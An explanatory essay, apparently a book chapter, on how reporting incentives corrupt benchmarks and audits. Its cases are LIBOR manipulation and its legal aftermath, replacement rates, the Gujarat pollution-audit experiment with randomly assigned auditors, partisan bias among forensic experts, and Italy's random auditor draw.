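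If a company borrowed at "LIBOR plus 2 percent", its interest payments rose and fell with LIBOR. According to *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015), banks introduced LIBOR in 1969 to attract international borrowers such as the Shah of Iran. A published rate let a borrower see whether a bank's offer was competitive.

Traders later used LIBOR in derivatives on a far larger scale. In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays LIBOR on it, but neither hands over the sum itself. By 2012, contracts that used LIBOR had a combined face value of more than $300 trillion.

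Nobody paid the panel banks for accurate answers. Unless a regulator or a court stepped in, a bank earned the same for an honest figure as for a false one, so its margin for truth-telling was zero. But its derivatives gained or lost money whenever the rate moved.

### How far one bank could move the rate

LIBOR was a trimmed average. When 16 banks reported, the administrator's agent ranked their figures, discarded the highest four and the lowest four, and averaged the other eight. A bank whose figure stayed among those eight moved the rate by an eighth of any change it made. If it raised its figure by 8 basis points, LIBOR rose by 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). For a trader due to receive three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion, that increase was worth $10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼, or $250,000.

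The changes could be much smaller than that. In November 2005 a supervisor of derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York told the bank's London submitter that his team would prefer a high one-month rate, because it was due to receive interest on about $15 billion. The submitter had planned to report 4.29 percent but reported 4.295 instead. The other seven figures in the middle were all 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063. By the same arithmetic, the favour was worth about $7,800.

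To see what trimming prevents, suppose the 16 honest figures run from 4.20 to 4.35 percent in steps of one basis point. The middle eight average 4.275 percent. The table shows what happens if some banks report 5 percent instead.

| Banks that report 5% (honest figures) | Rise in LIBOR, in basis points | Gain on $10 billion for three months |
|---|---|---|
| One bank (4.35%) | 0 | $0 |
| One bank (4.27%) | 0.625 | $156,000 |
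| Two banks (4.26% and 4.27%) | 1.5 | $375,000 |
| Four banks (4.26% to 4.29%) | 3 | $750,000 |
| Five banks (4.26% to 4.30%) | 11.75 | $2.9 million |

In a plain average of all 16 figures, the bank in the second row would have raised the rate by 4.6 points and gained $1.1 million. Trimming removes most of that effect, and a report of 5 percent gains the bank no more than one of 4.33 percent. But the bank still gains by pushing its own figure out of the middle, because the next-highest figure takes its place. Traders knew this. In 2005, a senior Barclays trader in New York wrote to a colleague in London, "WE HAVE TO GET KICKED OUT OF THE FIXINGS TOMORROW!!" Duffie and Stein reproduce this and other messages from the American regulator's case.

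Trimming also fails if enough banks cooperate. It removes the four highest reports, so if five banks submit absurdly high figures, one stays in the average. The banks would need positions that gain from the same move, and five reports of 5 percent would look very odd, so a careful group would exaggerate less. A trader could also influence other banks' reports without their knowledge. Submitters often asked brokers where the market was, and Leggatt notes that some brokers who earned large commissions from a trader were willing to help him.

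A median would have completely defeated the Deutsche Bank request, since the eighth and ninth figures that day were both 4.29. But a median isn't always the better choice. In *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, Hernando-Veciana (2025) finds that the formula that makes it most costly to push a benchmark to a given level depends on whether the manipulator's cost comes from the size of each distortion or the number of prices distorted.

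If distorting a price costs the square of the distortion, moving the mean of 15 identical prices by one point costs at least 15, the cost of shifting every price by one point. Moving the median by one point takes only eight such shifts and costs 8, so the mean is harder to manipulate. If each altered price instead costs a flat fee of 1, however large the change, shifting a single price by 15 points moves the mean at a cost of 1, while moving the median still costs 8. Where both kinds of cost matter and the honest prices are all the same, Hernando-Veciana finds that a trimmed average is best, with more trimming as the flat fee grows in importance. LIBOR probably had both kinds of cost, because a trader had to win over a submitter at each bank, whatever the size of the favour, and a submitter took a bigger risk with a more conspicuous figure.

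### Profit and reputation

Banks also misreported, independently of their swaps, to avoid looking financially weak. LIBOR's administrator published each figure with the bank's name. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a bank that reported higher borrowing costs than its rivals risked alarming lenders, who might then have refused to lend to it. Some banks therefore reported less than they expected to pay, a practice known as lowballing.

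A derivatives trader might want a high three-month rate on Monday and a low one on Tuesday, depending on which contracts were due. But a bank that lowballed always pushed the figure down, for as long as it worried about looking weak. Trimming the lowest and highest figures from the average did not prevent this, because the bank wanted readers to see its own low figure, and they saw it even if the administrator left it out. If most of the panel lowballed, the average fell too.

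Hiding the individual figures is a better remedy. The administrator later began withholding them for three months, by which time they are a poor guide to a bank's current health. The delay doesn't reduce the trading motive, because a swap's payout depends on the average whether or not the individual figures are public. It may even help a dishonest trader slightly, since outsiders can no longer spot an odd figure on the day.

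Lowballing was easier to notice than a figure altered slightly for a trader. The banks' figures were implausibly close together during the crisis, which is partly why newspapers began to suspect manipulation in 2008. To spot a figure altered for a trader, an investigator has to know what derivatives the bank held that morning.

### What investigators and economists found

The traders' own messages were the best evidence of the trading motive. Britain's financial regulator found that UBS, a Swiss bank, had made more than 1,000 improper submissions without help from other banks, according to *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017). By early 2017, the fines across all banks had passed $9 billion. Deutsche Bank paid the most, $3.5 billion, and UBS paid $1.5 billion.

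The UBS penalty, spread over 1,000 submissions, comes to about $1.5 million per submission. If a bank had foreseen a fine of that size, a one-in-six chance of paying it would have been reason enough to turn down a $250,000 gain. This comparison is rough, because UBS also colluded with others and no one has published what each submission earned. The calculation is also different for a trader whose bonus depends on this year's profits and whose employer will pay the fine several years later.

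Estimates of the damage are less certain than the evidence of intent. The economist Thomas Youle calculated in 2014 that manipulation lowered LIBOR by 8 basis points between 2007 and 2009. On a $200,000 loan tied to LIBOR, that would have saved the borrower $160 a year at the lender's expense. Another group of economists found that LIBOR tracked other measures of banks' borrowing costs in normal times but was lower than them at the height of the crisis, when one would expect it to be higher. Such a gap suggests that banks misreported their costs but doesn't show why they did it.

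Youle and Connan Snider found more direct evidence of a trading motive. A bank that wants to move the average without straying too far from the truth has no reason to go beyond the point where the administrator discards its figure. Reports should therefore cluster around the cut-offs between the middle eight and the rest, and in the LIBOR data they do. Concern only for how its own figure looked would give a bank no reason to stop at those cut-offs.

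The penalties also led banks to stop contributing, because membership earned a bank little and now exposed it to fines and lawsuits. Of the 44 banks that contributed to EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for euros, 18 had left the panel by 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014). With 26 banks instead of 44, each remaining report counted for about 70 percent more in the average, which made the rate easier to move.

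### When an opinion is a lie

Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Seven were convicted at trial, two pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted. The best known was Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud in 2015, and he served five and a half years in prison, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions*. Carlo Palombo, who traded at Barclays, received a four-year sentence in 2019 over EURIBOR.

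Hayes admitted that he had asked submitters for figures that suited his trades. He argued that on most mornings there was no single right answer. If a bank could have borrowed at anything from 1.21 to 1.25 percent, he said, any figure in that range was a valid submission, and he had only asked for the high or low end. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission was not genuine or honest if the submitter had taken any account of a trading advantage. Hayes did not dispute that he had sought such an advantage, so the jury had little left to decide.

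On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this instruction was wrong. A submission stated an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion. Whether he held it was a question of fact for the jury. The court also rejected the Court of Appeal's view that the question put to banks always had one correct answer, the lowest rate at which the bank could borrow. It quashed both convictions because the trial judges had misdirected the juries.

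The court did not find that Hayes and Palombo were innocent, or that banks were free to skew their reports. Leggatt wrote that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted each of them, and that a jury might well infer from a trading motive that the figure was not the submitter's real opinion. The Serious Fraud Office decided not to seek a retrial of either man, as reported in LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). Five more cases may be unsafe, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025).

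An American appeals court had gone further in 2022, when it reversed the convictions of Matthew Connolly, the Deutsche Bank supervisor who had asked for a high rate in 2005, and his colleague Gavin Black. The court held that a figure was not false if the bank could have borrowed at that rate, whatever the motive for choosing it. Leggatt pointed out that under this test an inflated figure could never be false, because a bank can always find a lender if it pays more than the market rate.

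Even under the British test, a submitter can give a trader some help without telling a provable lie. Suppose he honestly cannot choose between 2.50 and 2.53 percent. Reporting 2.53 instead of 2.50 can move LIBOR by three-eighths of a basis point, which is worth about $94,000 on $10 billion for three months. A prosecutor would have to show what he thought. In the basic inequality, d is close to zero for a lie that small, so even a long prison sentence may not deter it. Parliament created a specific offence of misleading a benchmark's administrator in 2012, but it too requires a false or misleading statement.

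### Asking the other banks

Coulter and colleagues designed a version of LIBOR that calculates the rate from loans the panel banks have actually taken out. It fines a bank whose loans look out of line, without having to prove what anyone thought.

The administrator needs some honest figures to tell what is out of line. Once LIBOR is final for the day, the administrator asks each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others. It then draws a random threshold rate for each borrower. If any banks named a rate at or below the threshold, one of them, chosen at random, must lend to that borrower at the threshold rate.

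Suppose a bank would break even on a loan to a rival at 4 percent. If it says 4.1 and the threshold is 4.05, it misses a profitable loan. If it says 3.9 and the threshold is 3.95, it may have to lend at a loss. Saying 4 avoids both mistakes. Its swaps give it no reason to say anything else, because they depend on LIBOR, which the administrator has already set. The rival doesn't have to accept an unwanted loan, because the administrator borrows the money itself and repays it only if a similar loan to the rival would have been repaid.

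The administrator compares each bank's loans with a mixture of the other banks' loans and these stated rates, leaving out anything the bank itself supplied. The fine grows with the square of the difference. Let R be what a bank gains when LIBOR rises by one unit, n the number of banks and T the number of loans each takes out. A bank with a stake of R then distorts the rate on each loan by

R / (nT × (δ + a)),

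where δ measures what it costs to borrow at an artificial rate and a measures the size of the fine. If the fine is three times as heavy as the natural cost, the distortion falls to a quarter of what it would be without fines. As with the flood advisers under a quadratic rule, it never reaches zero.

Different banks' stakes partly cancel out, because some banks gain when the rate rises and others gain when it falls. Coulter and colleagues therefore prefer more banks to more loans per bank. Sixteen banks with five loans each supply as many loans as eight banks with ten each, but the expected squared error from the banks' stakes is half as large.

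Under this design, an honest bank that borrows at an unusual rate also pays a fine, which gives banks a reason to stay close to the rate they expect others to report. The administrator may have to borrow on poor terms so that banks answer the lending question honestly. The model also assumes that all the banks know one another's market rates.

Collusion remains the greatest difficulty. Two banks with similar stakes could lend to each other at an inflated rate, with one gaining what the other loses. The fines would still apply if those loans differed from everyone else's. But banks that deal with each other every day could also agree to misstate their lending rates, shifting the comparison in each other's favour. Coulter and colleagues accept that their mechanism can discourage collusion but not eliminate it.

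### Weighing trades by size

A benchmark administrator without the power to fine can still choose how much each trade counts. Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak analysed this choice. In their model, a manipulator accepts a loss by buying above the fair price or selling below it, then recovers the money on other contracts that follow the benchmark.

Small trades are the cheapest to distort. Oil traders reportedly offered small amounts at a loss to lower a published price, then bought whole shiploads at that price. In the 2014 version, which Duffie and Dworczak summarised for the World Economic Forum, the best formula gives tiny trades almost no weight. The weight rises with size but levels off for large trades, because someone with an enormous stake is willing to distort a large trade too.

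They also found that the most accurate benchmark allows some manipulation. To remove every incentive to cheat, an administrator would have to ignore or underweight so many honest trades that the rate would become less accurate overall.

If a trade's weight levels off as its size grows, a manipulator can gain influence by splitting trades. For example, if a $100 million trade counts only five times as much as a $10 million trade, splitting it into ten equal pieces doubles its influence. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust benchmark design*, show that when the administrator can't detect or prevent splitting, the best linear unbiased formula is the volume-weighted average price. This formula weights each trade in proportion to its size, so splitting a trade doesn't change its influence. The published version, Duffie and Dworczak (2021), also identifies the only linear formula that resists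 a certain form of collusion among traders.

Suppose the rate is a volume-weighted average of trades that add up to V. To move it by one basis point, someone who makes a tenth of the trades has to distort her own prices by 10 basis points, and someone who makes half has to distort them by 2. Either way, the move costs her one basis point on V. If she has other contracts tied to the rate with a face value of P, she gains one basis point on P. Manipulation is therefore profitable when P is larger than V, as long as she can find people to trade with and the other prices don't change.

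LIBOR would have failed this test badly. On some days only three to eight real loans underlay the three-month dollar rate, according to *Designing an Efficient Reference Rate* (Brugler, de Roure and colleagues, 2026). With eight loans of $50 million each, moving their average by one basis point would cost $10,000, while the trader with the $10 billion position would still make $250,000 from the move.

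### The rates that replaced LIBOR

Duffie and Stein, who each helped to lead an official group on reform, therefore proposed two changes besides the switch from opinions to trades. They wanted LIBOR to draw on a wider range of bank borrowing, including money that banks raise from other investors, and they wanted most derivatives to stop using it. Many traders needed only a measure of general interest rates, not of what banks paid each other. They used LIBOR because its wide use made their contracts easy to buy and sell, and nobody wanted to be the first to leave.

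Regulators eventually moved markets off LIBOR. Most LIBOR rates in pounds, euros, Swiss francs and yen ended after 2021, and the last dollar rates ended on 30 September 2024. The main replacements are based on actual overnight loans. SOFR, in the United States, measures the cost of borrowing against government bonds, and SONIA, in Britain, measures the cost of borrowing without collateral. An earlier study by Brugler and two co-authors found that the new rates had less random noise than LIBOR in four of the five markets they examined. Manipulation is one source of such noise, but the finding doesn't prove that manipulation fell.

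Web searches turn up no estimate of what it would cost to move SOFR or SONIA. Markets Media reports that market participants, giving an impression rather than a measurement, told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that "enormous trading volumes would be required" to manipulate SONIA.

SOFIA, a smaller Australian rate still in a test phase, is based on about A$7 billion of overnight loans a day. Moving it by one basis point for one day would cost roughly A$1,900 if the administrator did no trimming. Because the loans last only one night, a trader whose contract follows the three-month average would have to repeat this every day, at a total cost of about A$175,000. She would gain about A$250,000 on a position of A$10 billion, so the attack could still be profitable, though less so than a false LIBOR submission, which cost nothing.

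The manipulators also have to actually lose money. When someone borrows at an artificially high rate, the lender collects the extra interest, so if the lender is another part of the same company or a partner in the scheme, the manipulators as a group lose nothing. Brugler and colleagues recommend that SOFIA's administrator require firms to report loans between related parties and exclude those loans from the rate. They also recommend discarding the highest 5 percent of loans by volume, in addition to the lowest 25 percent that the original method discarded. The administrator has adopted most of their recommendations.

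The WM/Reuters currency rates were manipulated even though they were based on real trades. At the time, those trades came from within 30 seconds of 4 p.m., which left the rates open to the kind of late push that moved the five-minute Bitcoin contract. Coulter and colleagues name collusion among traders as one of the main causes of the scandal.

Some thinly traded rates are also still in use. Australian futures with a face value of A$35 trillion depend on a bank bill rate whose three-month version was based on about A$0.6 billion of trades a day in 2024. Those futures settle on many different dates, but a trader with A$6 billion of them settling on one day would hold about ten times the value of the trades that set the rate.

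On days when almost nobody trades, the administrators of some benchmarks use what their rules call expert judgement. Brugler and colleagues found that noise in SOFIA was four to five times higher on days with very little trading, and they suggest using judgement below a threshold of between 10 and 20 transactions. The rate then depends on someone's opinion again, so the administrator has to make sure that the expert has no position in contracts tied to it.

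## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect

An expert with no contracts tied to a benchmark can still have a stake in what she reports if she hopes the same client will hire her again. Auditors are usually in this position. When a factory has to show a regulator that it keeps within pollution limits, the regulator is the questioner and an auditor is the answerer, but the factory picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides a year later whether to use the same one.

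Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required audits of this kind since 1996, when its High Court introduced them for plants likely to pollute heavily. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied how well they worked. An audit firm visits each plant three times a year, samples its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state's pollution board. On paper, the firm is paid to take these measurements and risks its whole business if it files false reports, because the board can cancel its certificate and void its reports on other plants.

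The hope of repeat business can outweigh that risk. Suppose an audit firm has 15 clients and makes a profit of $100 a year from each. Gujarat lets a firm audit the same plant for up to three years in a row, so a harsh report in the first year may cost it the next two years' profit, or $200. If the board discovers a false report, the firm loses perhaps five years of profit from all 15 clients, or $7,500. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, a false report costs the firm $75 on average and saves it $200. If word of a harsh report would also drive away five other clients for two years, honesty costs $1,200, and it is more profitable than lying only if the chance of discovery is above 16 percent.

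Prices in Gujarat suggest that many auditors weren't taking measurements. Plants reported paying about $480 per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors and plant managers said that a report could cost as little as $200. Auditors who had already agreed to report a pass could save money by skipping the laboratory, which let them charge less than careful auditors.

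The same pressure may affect credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### A reform with four parts

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board on an experiment covering all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed audits from private firms. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

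The researchers picked each reformed plant's auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, which covered the cost of a real audit and a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700, which kept the average at $900.

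Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect them. The researchers could then compare the auditor's and the college's readings of the same pollutant at the same plant in both groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
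| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Auditors' average reading minus the colleges', in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell from about 29 in 100 readings to about 5, a cut of roughly 80 percent. The last row uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the colleges' readings varied. For one common test of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, so an understatement of 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

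Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 percent of plants had boiler-chimney dust readings just inside the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants, which suggests that they wrote down a safe figure instead of taking a sample. They still made up some readings after the reform, when they put 39 percent of plants just inside the limit and the colleges found 14 percent.

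### Which part did the work

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired the firm directly. The reform therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. It also didn't work by giving firms extra income that made them more scrupulous in general, since they had that income in both settings.

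The experiment can't show how much random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks each contributed, because every reformed plant got all three and the sample was too small to test them separately. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, which began a year later. Reported pollution at reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, while reports under the old system stayed flat. That comparison isn't randomised, and it depends on assumptions about how the earlier trend would have continued.

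The evidence on repeat checks is weaker. Soon after a college checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm's reports on plants outside the reform became more accurate, perhaps because it realised that the colleges could check those plants too.

Higher pay alone would probably have failed. The reform raised the average fee by about $420, but travelling to a plant and testing the samples cost about $520 more than not measuring. An auditor that expected no checks would have earned more by keeping the extra fee and not measuring. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. Random assignment at the old fee of $480 would also have been weak, since that didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

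### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at those under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but those readings were probably genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

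The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, and many of them stayed over the limit. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the pollution board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. If the board had ignored the reports, better audits might not have reduced pollution at all.

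### Experts who scored the same offenders

The Gujarat auditors seem to have deliberately invented their figures, but an expert can also favour the party that hired her while believing she is being fair. Many American states can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences if a court considers them dangerous, and each side may bring its own psychologist. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) note in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* that the state's experts had given much higher risk scores than the defence's in such cases. Court records can't show whether being hired biased the experts, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way.

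In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides at random, so that lawyers could not choose them. They had 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and the others for the defence. The experts first had two days of training in two standard scoring tools, and received $400 for the scoring. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who made mildly partisan remarks and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, hinted at more paid work.

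One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist, gives up to 40 points for traits such as superficial charm, so scores depend heavily on the examiner's judgement. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in the three main cases, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on average than defence experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 percent. Six points can matter to a court because 30 is the usual threshold for considering an offender dangerous.

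The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The other tool, the Static-99R, is more standardised. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports that the two sides differed significantly on it in only one of four cases. The two sides' scores also overlapped widely. In one case, prosecution experts gave Checklist scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34.

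### Bias without a lie

When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts named people unlike themselves. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and experienced evaluators suspected beginners. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) calls this a "blind spot". An expert who has just heard that many offenders never reoffend may pay more attention to the reassuring parts of a file without meaning to distort the score. The answers don't rule out deliberate distortion, though, since an expert who had done it would be unlikely to admit it.

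Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found some evidence of this. They asked 159 people with training in the field, many of them students, to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse for the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation, but those working for the defence picked out more evidence against it than those working for the victim's lawyer. This difference was small and only just statistically significant. The groups' hiring letters also stressed different facts, so participants may have been responding to those facts rather than to who was paying.

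A structured method for weighing rival explanations did not reduce the difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier teams that used the same hiring letters, but only one of them produced the bias. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, another experiment, by McAuliff and Arter, suggests that the bias is more likely when the evidence isn't blatantly flawed.

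Threatening to punish lies has little effect on someone who believes her own report. After the LIBOR scandal, British prosecutors had to show that a submitter did not hold the opinion he gave, and many of Murrie's experts apparently did hold theirs. Paying for accuracy can also reduce sincere bias, because a repeat measurement exposes an error whatever its cause, but the repeat measurement has to be more reliable than the original. A college can sample a chimney again, but nobody can measure today whether an offender will commit another crime. In such cases, the nearest substitute is probably a second opinion from someone who works for neither side.

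The two sides' experts gave different scores even though they were assigned at random and neither side had picked a friendly one, so random assignment was not enough to make them neutral. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from the hint of future work, because every expert also heard the partisan remarks and may have felt part of a team. It also had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's scores were further from the truth.

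Choice probably widens the gap in real cases, where experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases only for the defence, and this group opposed executions most strongly. None would work only for the prosecution. Another 42 would take no capital cases, so even a random draw from the willing experts would not represent the whole profession.

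### What a common pool costs

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The cost includes new pollution-control equipment but not running it, and the benefit depends on uncertain estimates of pollution's harm. The researchers paid the auditors with money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would accept a levy to pay for auditors they had not chosen. Whoever controls a permanent pool of audit fees could also make the audits unreliable by cutting the fee below the cost of measuring.

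Changing auditors at random also wastes what they have learned about a client. Little is lost when the job is inspecting a chimney, but a financial auditor may need months to understand a company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. This gives the company and the auditor more time to become friendly. But as long as somebody else decides where the auditor works next, it still gains nothing from the company's goodwill when the term ends.

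### Bribes after a random draw

A plant that cannot choose its auditor can still bribe the one assigned to it. Suppose an auditor with ten plants falsifies one report, and a repeat check would drop it from the highest rate of accuracy pay to the lowest on all ten. The auditor would lose $3,500 if checked, so with a 20 percent chance of a check its expected loss is $700. The expected loss would often be lower, because pay depended on average accuracy and one bad report among ten might not change the auditor's rate. A plant facing closure could easily offer more than $700. The auditor also risks losing its certificate, but only if the board acts on the results of the checks.

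The accuracy formula had weaknesses. It averaged differences in both directions, so an auditor could in principle offset a low reading at one plant with a high one at another. It also ranked auditors against one another, so if they all understated pollution equally, half of them would still earn the top rate.

The checkers who repeat the auditors' measurements can take bribes too. Duflo and colleagues observed the reform for only two years and warn that its effects might fade if the checkers began colluding with the auditors. Sending a different college each time would make lasting collusion harder, but it would require more colleges with the right equipment.

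Some plants can avoid an honest report without bribing anyone. Roughly 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit each year, and the reform did not significantly change that. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, which gave a plant time to switch on its filters for the day.

### Italy's lottery and India's new rules

Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' accounts and could reappoint them, but a 2011 law replaced this with a random draw from a large pool of experts. The law created a market in which the audited party does not hire its auditor directly, though Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of none. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. The law was part of a wider austerity package, but the other measures took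 effect at once, so the staggered switch helps to separate their effects from those of the draw.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the random draw broke the ties between mayors and auditors. Towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more in taxes. The improvement lasted, and it was largest where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors. It was also larger where the new auditors had more expertise, so a random draw may help less if it replaces a friendly expert with an independent novice. These results concern towns' finances, not the truth of the audit reports, but they suggest that independent selection can have lasting effects outside a short trial.

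After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States considered a milder change, which was to make companies switch auditors regularly. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets, supported the idea, but the reforms of 2002 did not require it, and companies kept the power to choose their auditors.

India's national government adopted part of the idea in August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the new rules provide for random assignment of environmental auditors, and that a designated agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance. Companies can still hire registered auditors to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* notes that the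 rules leave the fees, the payment process and the method of random assignment to later guidelines. If those guidelines let a company negotiate the fee with the auditor it is assigned, the auditor will still have a reason to please the company.
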